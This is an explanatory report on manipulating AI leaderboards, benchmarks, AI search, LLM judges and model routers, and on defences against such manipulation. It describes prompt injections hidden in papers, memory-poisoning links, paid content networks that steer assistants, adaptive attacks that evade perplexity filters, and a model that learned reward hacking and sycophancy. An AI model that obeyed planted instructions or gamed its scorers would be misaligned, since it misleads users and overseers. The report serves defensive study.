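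The data would be useful for training because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy's answers with Llama 3.1 8B's on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

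| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not help on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects. LMArena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the live site. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data helps with the kind of prompts Arena collects.

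### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's announcement, reproduced in the programmer Willison's *Llama 4*, reported that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model scored 1417 on Arena. That put it in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

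LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a user's post of 11 April that put this version in 32nd place.

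Meta said that it had experimented with a version optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and announced that it was changing its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

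Luck had little to do with the 30-place fall. Voters did prefer the experimental version, and more votes would have confirmed its score. The score was misleading because it belonged to a model that people could not get. This case is hard to reconcile with LMArena's later statement that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also enter clones openly, keep them all on the leaderboard, and advertise whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues analysed this strategy by assuming, in the arena's favour, that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that every model has one true strength. Under these assumptions, a clone has two effects.

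Submitting several copies of the same model gives a developer a lottery-ticket effect, because each copy gets its own votes and therefore another chance of a lucky rating. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

The clone also changes the competition, because every other model now has to play against it. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the original. Fleisig and colleagues tested adding copies of somebody else's model, which relies on a similar change in opponents. Hays and colleagues proved that the new-competitor effect on any model's chance of winning shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models, so quadrupling the votes per pair halves the upper bound on the effect.

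Their theorem gives conditions under which submitting another copy of a model helps its developer. On leaderboards that matter to the developer, the model must have a real chance of coming first, and there must be a real chance that none of the developer's models does. Another copy adds nothing if the model can't win or if the developer is already certain to. If both conditions hold, and the arena has enough models and enough votes per pair, the lottery-ticket effect outweighs any harm from the new competitor.

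To estimate the gain, the researchers treated Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They added one to five clones of each model in turn, simulated the votes, and recorded the highest rank that any copy reached. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Each further clone helped, but slightly less than the one before.

A gain of seven places is unusual. If two entries are equally good, the higher of their ratings is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, or 3.6 points with 3,000 votes each. That is about one place at Arena's average spacing near the top. The models that gained most had many rivals with almost the same rating, and gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as the one for coding.

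These results depend on the arena accepting the copies and collecting votes on each. An operator could refuse an obvious duplicate, but two slightly different versions from the same training run are harder to reject. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a ranking rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that doesn't require the operator to recognise clones.

### How many tests a developer must train on

Many leaderboards use fixed questions instead of votes, which lets developers train for them directly. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) distinguishes training on the test set, where the model sees the actual questions, from training on the test task, where it practises on similar questions in the same format. Training on the test task is hard to detect, and benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

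A benchmark usually combines many data sets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of them a developer must train on to reach first place. It treats each data set as a voter who ranks the models, so training on a data set is like bribing that voter to put the developer's model first.

How much rank a developer can gain by training for particular data sets depends on how the benchmark combines the results. If a benchmark ranks models by their average over ten data sets, the leader might average 80% and the challenger 70%, which puts the challenger 100 points behind in total. If the challenger scores 40% on one data set and 45% on another, training it until it gets perfect scores on those two adds 115 points and puts it first.

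The mean win rate is harder to raise. It is the share of other models that a model beats on each data set, averaged over all the data sets. Suppose there are ten data sets, and the leader beats 90% of the other models on average while the challenger beats 50% on each. The challenger is then 400 percentage points behind in total. Training on a data set can add at most 50 points, so the challenger would have to train on about eight of the ten to catch up.

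Gordienko and colleagues calculated the exact number for each of the 22 models on MMLU and the 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median across models.

| How the benchmark ranks models | MMLU (57 data sets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beating each rival on at least half the data sets | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

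A strong model needs to train on far fewer subjects to reach first place. Under the mean score, 14% of the models on MMLU could do so by training on five or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has thousands of models, only about 1% could.

The study also proves that choosing the cheapest data sets is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software found an exact solution for both benchmarks.

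The counts assume that training on a data set gives a perfect score on it and doesn't change scores on the others. A real developer might need to train on more data sets if its scores were not perfect, or fewer if training in one subject helped in another. When there are no ties, the mean win rate produces the same order as the Borda count, so adding or removing other models can change which of two models ranks higher. Partly for this reason, HELM, a benchmark project that had used the mean win rate, chose the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025.

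### Why training for the test may never settle down

Chen and colleagues studied a game in which all developers can train for a benchmark. Each developer knows how good everyone's model is and decides how much to spend on this training. Its payoff is the value of its rank minus what it spent.

In an invented example, model A would score 80 without special training and model B would score 79.5. Each unit of training adds one point and costs one unit of money, and first place is worth 3.5 units of money.

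1. B buys one unit of training and leads with 80.5.
2. A buys one unit and leads with 81.
3. They continue until each has bought three units, and A leads with 83 to 82.5.
4. To lead again, B would have to spend four units on a prize worth 3.5, so it stops training altogether.
5. A no longer needs its training either and stops too, which returns both to the start.

Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create contests between developers that have no Nash equilibrium. Whatever plans the developers choose, at least one of them would do better by changing its plan while the others keep theirs.

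Whenever an equilibrium exists in their model, the ranking matches the models' true quality. If first place were worth only half a unit in the example, B would not train, and A would stay ahead. The danger is a ranking that keeps changing with the latest round of training, so that a reader can't tell whether the leader is better or just prepared more recently.

Real developers don't know their rivals' exact strengths, and they release models over months instead of choosing all at once. The model therefore explains why the race continues, but it is not a forecast. There is separate evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks once every model had received the same preparation.

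### When a higher score is a real improvement

Training for a test can make a model better if the test covers what users need, just as practising for a good driving test helps someone learn to drive. Chen and colleagues say that training for a benchmark is not necessarily a sign of wrongdoing, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. If Arena's visitors want the same things as other users, a model trained on the visitors' prompts will be more useful to those other users too.

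The experiment with Arena data doesn't show whether this is so. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so a model could become much more helpful in conversation without scoring higher on it. On the other hand, GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard answers, and some of the gain may have come from a style that GPT-4o tends to rate highly. Blind votes by people on prompts from another service would be a better test.

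In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) asked whether competition makes models more alike. In their theory, developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win as many comparisons as possible. Developers that are equally efficient at improving each skill can end up with similar models, while one that improves coding more efficiently than its competitors may keep an advantage there.

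In data from Arena, developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals, but they kept some of their particular strengths. Usage on OpenRouter, where customers choose and pay for models, also spread across more developers. Purchases on OpenRouter don't affect a model's rank on Arena, so the spread is some evidence that the competing models were useful in different ways.

The category scores still come from Arena's voters, so a developer that learnt what those voters liked would also appear to catch up. Raman and colleagues found that scores at the top of the ranking had moved closer together as well, so a developer that gains ten points through luck or tuning now overtakes more competitors than it would have before.

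## How much manipulation has been documented in real use?

Researchers have mostly tested attacks on copies of a system, on old votes or on fixed lists of products. These tests show what an attacker could do, but manipulation in real use is harder to document because someone has to detect it. There is the most evidence for AI search, because the planted text is on public web pages.

### Journalists who planted false pages

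Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his invented ranking as fact within 24 hours. During the conversation, his interviewer searched Google for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping, and the AI summary named two officers he had also made up.

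Few other pages had probably covered either subject, so little contradicted Germain. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival page that ranked her first, the chatbot still named him. He thinks this was mainly because a BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false.

China's state broadcaster ran a similar test with an invented product. For a consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026, it used a service called Liqing GEO to publish more than a dozen articles about Apollo-9, a smart wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors". Two AI models then recommended it. This took hours according to Cheng (2026), *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, and days according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*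 (2026) reports that some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots later answered that the wristband wasn't real.

ByteDance replied that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected. Alibaba said that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, but a model can reason normally and still repeat false information from a web page.

These tests show that the trick works on live services, but not how often sellers use it. The Star describes a Chinese press report about a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package and appeared at the top of several assistants' recommendations. Caixin Global reports that, for about 50,000 yuan a quarter, GEO vendors guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask an AI about a client's earnings will see the client's version. That figure is a sales claim, which vendors have a strong incentive to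 exaggerate.

### GEOHunter

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one network of paid articles from the accounts that post them to the AI answers that cite them. The researchers invented a company and paid a commercial GEO vendor for two articles promoting it. The articles appeared on two accounts, one on Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also hosts articles, and one on the news platform 360kuai.

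Every paid article has to name the client, so client names lead from one account to the next:

1. A language model reads the titles an account has posted and picks out likely clients.
2. The program keeps names that ordinary writers rarely mention and searches the platforms for other accounts with those names in their titles.
3. It accepts an account that has posted since the start of 2025 and shows a sign of coordination. The account may promote several clients, share titles with another account that promotes the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
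4. It then searches the accepted accounts in the same way.

Researchers found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu. They analysed 1,985 of the accounts and counted 466,357 promotional articles. The median account on Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles evidently depend on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers. Among articles for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and exam courses.

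The count is approximate because only the two ordered articles are known to have been paid for. Software classified the rest, and a human checker agreed with it on 89% of 153 articles. In a check of 72 accounts, 60 of the 65 that the method accepted belonged to the network. The five others were ordinary accounts, and the check included only seven of those, so the method may be poor at excluding them. The researchers estimate that they also missed about a third of the accounts they could have found on Bilibili by searching for names.

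To see whether the articles reached AI answers, the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network targets. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that they could retrieve. The share rises to 7.2% if it includes copies on other sites, recognised by title or byline, and to 20% if it includes every page that named the client, though the 20% figure also counts genuine coverage.

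In a second test, they asked about 14 other clients' categories and compared how often answers named the client and the category's leading brand.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | Cited pages at the broadest count | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 25% | not counted | not counted |
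| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Baidu's assistant cited the network most, and 27% of its citations came from Baidu's own platform. The ChatGPT figures come from versions of GPT-4o with web search, so they are weak evidence about the current product.

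In the second test, assistants named the clients in 52% of all answers and the leading brands in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles, though 52% seems high for little-known brands. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page did and 15% otherwise, but a brand that is popular for other reasons would also show this pattern. Clients that had published more articles did no better. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four others. The study shows that paid articles reach AI assistants, but not how many recommendations result from them.

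The clearest sign of influence involves a bicycle brand that 188 accounts had promoted in 1,185 articles. Many of the articles called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client brand's title to commercial promotion. Assistants mentioned a stock-advice firm's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although the network had published articles defending the firm.

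The network adapted after the March broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. In December 2025, 50% of the promotional articles from its main Bilibili accounts had titles offering a ranking. By September 2026 the share had fallen to 18%, and titles phrased as a buyer's question had become more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall.

Laboratory success rates, such as the 80% that Jin and colleagues measured, are a poor guide to what such a network achieves, because the network first has to get assistants to retrieve its articles. It does this by posting ordinary-looking recommendations on sites the assistants already search, so a filter for strange strings or hidden commands would miss them.

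Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) reported the change on 15 May, and Google described it as a clarification. The policy applies only to Google Search, and its wording doesn't show how well Google enforces it.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

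Some companies try to influence visitors' AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button can open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the site in later conversations.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 such prompts from 31 companies, found in links from 60 days of email traffic. All came from real businesses, including health and finance companies and one security vendor. Promoters of free software for making the buttons advertise it as a way to get more citations from AI.

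Microsoft documented attempts to manipulate assistants through links, but didn't report how many people clicked them or how often an assistant followed the instructions. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells security software, and in the same post it explains how customers can use that software to search for these links.

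OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, raised the number of companies from 31 to "over 50", probably because of a mix-up between companies and prompts.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The best-documented attempts to manipulate judges come from academic publishing. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a site for sharing papers, often before peer review. They used white text on a white background, or text too small to read, to instruct any AI reviewer to assess the paper favourably.

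Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes Nikkei's count of 17 papers with hidden prompts, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 by searching for typical phrases. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nature independently found 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. These counts probably overlap heavily, so adding them would overstate the total.

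Anyone can confirm that the hidden text is there by selecting it, but its purpose is more open to dispute. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, reports that one researcher decided the practice was inappropriate and withdrew his paper, while another defended it as protection against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI. But an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have asked the AI to include a telltale word instead of asking for praise, which also benefits the author.

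Elsevier bans reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. If every reviewer obeyed the ban, a hidden instruction in a paper submitted to Elsevier would have no effect.

None of the counts shows that an instruction changed a reviewer's decision. Injected instructions often raised judges' scores in laboratory tests, but a conference paper normally has several reviewers, and some may read it without AI.

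Eighteen papers is a tiny number for a site that receives thousands every week, but the searches couldn't find every case. A search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently. The search of published papers in July 2025 found none, but authors could have removed the text after review. Outsiders also can't inspect most conference submissions. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as the only one that discloses the papers it rejects.

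### Arenas and routers

On arenas, the documented cases involve developers. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on the live site, and developers privately tested many model versions there. Arena, which runs the site, confirmed the main facts. But the vote-rigging results come from simulations with old votes. A reliable count of rigged votes would have to come largely from Arena, because outsiders can't see which accounts cast them. Arena has mixed reasons to publish one, since a high number would show both that its checks work and that people are attacking its ranking.

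Researchers have manipulated the routing of their own queries on live commercial services. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show whether paying customers do the same. Such manipulation would also be hard to recognise, because an honest request for step-by-step reasoning can change the routing about as much as an attacker's suffix.

### Rankings by use

OpenRouter also ranks models by usage, which it measures by counting the tokens each model reads and writes. A model that gives long answers therefore ranks higher than a concise one with the same number of requests. OpenRouter warns that token counts don't measure users or spending.

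Free offers can probably change OpenRouter's ranking a lot. In late October 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth for the week with 12.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times its total for the week before. It averaged 1.8 trillion tokens a day that week, but on the latest day it was missing from the top ten, even though the tenth-placed model had only 625 billion. The paid version's use had doubled in a day, and it ranked ninth. These changes would be consistent with a free offer having just ended, though OpenRouter doesn't give the reason.

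Offering a model for free is not manipulation in itself, because people really use the model, and OpenRouter labels free versions and ranks them separately. The ranking misleads only readers who think it shows what customers would pay for.

A developer could also raise its own model's ranking by sending it queries. Tenth place for the week took 5.19 trillion tokens, which would cost $519,000 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million, although a developer that also sold the model would get much of that back. The trending list is far cheaper to enter because it ranks models by percentage growth and requires only a million tokens in the week. One model came sixth with 6.33 million tokens, which would cost 63 cents at the same price. The list is therefore weak evidence of popularity, though these figures don't show that anyone has bought a place on it.

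### Who has reason to report manipulation

The companies that run assistants can see the most manipulation, but they would lose users' trust if they admitted that sellers steer their recommendations. Researchers see less of it. Tang and colleagues mapped only one network and couldn't test Doubao because it blocks access from outside mainland China. Doubao is by far China's most widely used chatbot, with about 155 million weekly users in December 2025, according to The Star.

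GEO vendors and security firms, on the other hand, benefit if the problem looks large. Estimates of the GEO market are no better as a measure of it. The Star cites iiMedia Research, which valued China's GEO industry at about $5.1 billion in 2025. Caixin Global cites Global Info Research, which expects the GEO market to grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031. If that growth rate also applied from 2025, the market would have been worth

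7.3 / 1.33^6 ≈ $1.3 billion

in 2025, about a quarter of the other firm's figure for China alone. Both estimates also include money that companies spent on honest editing.

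## How can judges and routers be hardened against crafted text?

An operator can screen text before it reaches the scorer, retrain the scorer, or limit what an attacker gains from a successful trick. Tests of these defences are hard to interpret unless they state what the attacker knew, because a filter that catches old strings may miss new ones written to get past it. The most informative tests use an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and searches for text that beats it.

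### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags a query if a language model assigns it too low a probability. The operator sets the threshold using trusted queries. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can score the queries, so the check takes little compute. The operator can reject a flagged query or send it to the weak model.

The researchers who built the prefixes for RouteLLM's four routers tried this on school maths problems. For a prefix built against the similarity-weighted router, a threshold of 55 flagged 97% of the attacked queries and 3% of the normal ones.

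They then made the attack adaptive. Instead of keeping whichever prefix the router scored highest, their program now kept the one with the highest value of

router score - 0.01 × |perplexity of the prefix - target|

The target was the average perplexity of 100 ordinary maths problems. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the queries with the new prefix. In a random pair of one attacked and one normal maths problem, the attacked one had the higher perplexity 66–71% of the time, depending on the router; chance would give 50%. On the other two question sets, the filter did hardly better than chance.

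The disguise made the attack somewhat weaker. On multiple-choice questions, the upgrade rate fell from 100% to 66% on the BERT router and from 90% to 59% on the similarity-weighted one. But on every router and question set, at least half of the queries meant for the weak model still reached the strong one.

Perplexity filters flag improbable text, so they can miss attacks that read naturally. When Zhang and colleagues tested one, it cut the success of searched prefixes to about a third, but openings written by GPT-4o still worked 93–100% of the time. The short everyday strings that fool judges would get through for the same reason.

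A language model could check whether each query looks natural, or paraphrase it to remove odd strings. Both require an extra model call per query. At the earlier prices of 20 units for the strong model and 1 for the weak one, sending half the queries to the weak model saves an average of 9.5 units per query. A check by a model priced like the weak one would reduce that saving by 1 unit, and a check by the strong model would cost more than routing saves. Paraphrasing can also make answers worse, because models are sensitive to wording.

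### Filtering commands and marking off the answer

Judges also need protection from injected commands. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe a filter that searches the submitted text for phrases such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, then removes or replaces them. The filter adds almost no overhead, but an attacker can reword the command. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that such filters also miss text that sways the judge without giving a command, because they detect attacks by their command phrases.

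Stripping imitation formatting codes from the input, which Li, Wu and Liu tried, did nothing for Qwen3-30B, since ordinary words fool it too.

An operator can also make it clearer which text is untrusted, without removing any of it. Li, Xu and colleagues tested methods that do this by adding text to the judge's prompt or changing its structure. Delimiters mark where the answer begins and ends. A "sandwich" repeats the operator's instructions after the answer, so the judge reads them last. StruQ goes further and puts instructions and data in separate channels.

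The first two add only a few tokens to each prompt. But an attacker who knows the markers can forge them, as happened in the null model's reply. Markers that change at random with every prompt would be harder to forge. None of this helps against a blank answer, which contains no instruction for the judge to follow.

### Retraining a judge on empty answers

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples of an attack to a scorer's training data. To build the Master-RM judges, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project. They sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to the questions, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually introduces a method without solving anything. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the original 160,000 answers, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. None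 of the added sentences matched the ten strings they used for testing.

The earlier project had trained a judge, Qwen2.5-RLVR, on the 160,000 examples alone. That judge started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the smaller Master-RM, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding the fragments. On one collection of general questions, the earlier judge accepted a blank space as the correct answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the smaller Master-RM. The larger Master-RM, with 32 billion parameters, still accepted it 3.9% of the time.

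Retraining did not make the smaller judge stricter with good answers. Its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It agreed with GPT-4o as closely as the earlier judge did.

The attacker in this test knew nothing about the defence, since the ten strings were fixed in advance. Li, Wu and Liu later tested both 7-billion-parameter judges with the strings they had found by searching on other models. The table gives the share of questions on which the judge accepted at least one string as correct when it was submitted as the whole answer.

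| Question set | Ten known strings: earlier judge | Ten known strings: Master-RM | New strings: earlier judge | New strings: Master-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| General subjects | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

Master-RM resisted the new strings far better than general-purpose judges, but hardly better than the earlier judge. Its 20,000 extra examples had trained it to reject the known strings and similar ones, so most of its resistance to the new strings must have come from something other than those examples. The new strings were also not designed to fool Master-RM, and a search that targeted it directly might find more that work.

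### Variety matters more than number

Li, Wu and Liu also retrained the Llama-based Omni-Judge on the strings they had found on Llama models, then tested it on those they had found on other model families. It learnt to reject every training string, but its false-positive rate on the strings from other families rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%.

The training strings were too alike. When the researchers sorted them into nine types by form, such as short ordinary text or imitation chat formatting, and gave each type equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0%. Training on ten strings that covered all nine types lowered it to 4.0%, while training on the ten strings that individually fooled the judge most often raised it to 98.2%, far worse than with no retraining. All of these retrained judges still accepted every correct answer in the test. The ten-string figures come from single training runs, so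 the exact numbers may not hold, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.0% and 98.2%.

The researchers then reran their search on the hardened judges, and none of the candidates worked. The search could use each hardened judge's predictions, but the researchers didn't adapt it to get around the retraining. New strings found on two other models still fooled Omni-Judge 12.3% of the time.

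They also trained a small model on maths problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. Ten runs used the original judge and ten used a hardened one, and each run produced 8,000 answers.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run, on average | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |

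Using the judge in training is a better test than a list of strings, because the model being trained could produce any text. General-Verifier had accepted the new strings on fewer than 4% of questions, but it failed in all five runs as the judge in training. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier made up the missing answer and then approved it.

### Hardening reward models

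*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to produce answers that a reward model overrates, then adds these answers to the reward model's training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit, and language models trained with them performed better.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained two Llama models against ordinary and hardened reward models. The Llama models trained against hardened reward models moved less from their starting point, and a separate language model acting as judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no significant additional gain. The judge's preference is weak evidence if the judge shares the reward model's weaknesses.

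Another approach monitors the reward model's internal activations during an attack. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to search for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, and trains a second to recognise those answers from the activations. A detector trained on one kind of task also helped with others. The attacks carried over too, since a model trained to cheat on coding tasks became more sycophantic without any reward for flattery.

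*HARVE* (2026) needs no retraining. A reward model computes its score by multiplying each of many internal numbers by a weight and adding up the results. *HARVE* compares good answers with versions that exploit the scorer, finds the combinations of internal numbers that set the exploits apart, and removes their influence from the weights. In a toy model with

score = 2 × accuracy + 1 × padding

it would change the padding weight to 0. Real reward models don't label their internal numbers, and one combination may carry both a sign of quality and a sign of cheating. The method nevertheless beat fine-tuning on 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers and preserved the eight reward models' general ability. The pairs were fixed, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone optimised answers against the edited weights.

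### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard to protect routers. They examined the internal activations of the router based on a fine-tuned language model and found that queries with an attack prefix formed a tight cluster, close to hard queries and clearly apart from simple ones. The router therefore classes an attacked query as hard, but a separate detector might still learn to tell it from a query that really is hard.

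RerouteGuard is trained to compare queries in pairs. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, and a classifier predicts whether the two queries are of the same kind, both normal or both attacked. In use, the system pairs each new query with four known normal queries and blocks it if the classifier labels at least three of the four pairs as different. The paper's abstract mentions adaptive thresholding, but the published procedure uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for each comparison.

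Comparing pairs made a large difference. A version that classified each query on its own wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal maths and multiple-choice questions.

The full system was 99–100% accurate on each of four question sets and stopped every attack in the main test. It took 0.009 seconds per query, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers themselves. The prefixes in the test were new to the detector, but they came from the same three methods as those in its training data.

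Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. An attacker who could see only the scores of the router and the detector never succeeded, but one who could also use the detector's parameters succeeded 26–32% of the time. An operator should therefore keep those parameters private, although a determined attacker might build a surrogate detector, as R²A does for routers.

### When most alarms are false

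High accuracy in a test doesn't mean that most flagged queries are attacks. Suppose a detector flags 99% of attacks and 2.5% of honest queries, and one query in 1,000 is an attack. Then 100,000 queries contain 100 attacks, and the detector flags

100 × 0.99 = 99 attacks

99,900 × 0.025 ≈ 2,498 honest queries

Only 99 of the 2,597 flagged queries, or 3.8%, are attacks. In a test where half the queries are attacks, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 97.5% of the queries the same detector flagged would be attacks.

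RerouteGuard's false-positive rate is uncertain. The paper gives an average below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. At 4%, the detector would flag 3,996 of 99,900 honest queries, and only 2.4% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

The false alarms also fall on people who need the strong model. RerouteGuard classified 96% of genuinely hard queries correctly, so it would block about 4% of them. If the operator sent those to the weak model instead, the loss would be smaller. On the maths problems, GPT-4o solved 58% and the weak model 14%, so sending 4% of the questions to the weak model would lower accuracy by

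0.04 × (58 - 14) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

That may be an acceptable price during an attack, but it is a poor bargain for a service that nobody is attacking.

### Comparisons and panels of judges

Some measures work without recognising the attack. Maloyan and Namiot recommend comparing answers instead of scoring them, which fits the earlier finding that short phrases rarely win comparisons. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference in both orders takes 2 judgements, so 16 answers need 32 judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 240. Comparisons still need protection from injected text, as the null model showed.

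They also recommend using a panel of different judge models, and tested panels of three, five and seven. The panel's result is the majority verdict or, for numerical grades, the median, so one fooled judge can't determine it alone.

A majority vote among judges helps only if the attack usually fails on each judge. If an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time, independently of the others, it fools a majority 13% of the time. If it fools each judge 65% of the time, which is realistic for small open models, it fools a majority 80% of the time, so a panel of weak judges can be easier to fool than any one of its members.

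Maloyan and Namiot's panels also needed at least 60% agreement to decide. With three or five judges, any majority on a yes-or-no question is enough, but a panel of seven needs five votes. In the 30% example, the attack would succeed against seven judges only 2.9% of the time, but the panel would reach no decision in another 32% of cases. Someone would have to read those answers. The panel also costs several times as much as one judge.

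Real judges don't fail independently, since a string built to fool one often fools others. The same is true of routers. When Zhang and colleagues had four of them vote on each query, the attacks still succeeded 99–100% of the time. In earlier experiments cited in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using a panel of reward models slowed the exploitation of their errors but didn't prevent it. The members of a panel need different weaknesses, and choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that.

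Disagreement among AI judges can be a sign of crafted text. Maloyan and Namiot analysed a contest on the data-science site Kaggle in which people wrote essays to make AI judges disagree as much as possible. The winning entry combined a long run of rare words with an instruction to give a particular grade. An operator could have treated the resulting split between the judges as a reason to read the essay.

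### Checks that don't need a judge's opinion

Giving a judge the reference answer is not enough protection, since the judges that accepted blank answers had been given one. It helps more if an ordinary program makes the comparison, for example by extracting the final number from a solution and checking whether it equals the reference. A blank answer then fails, and no instruction in the text can change the check.

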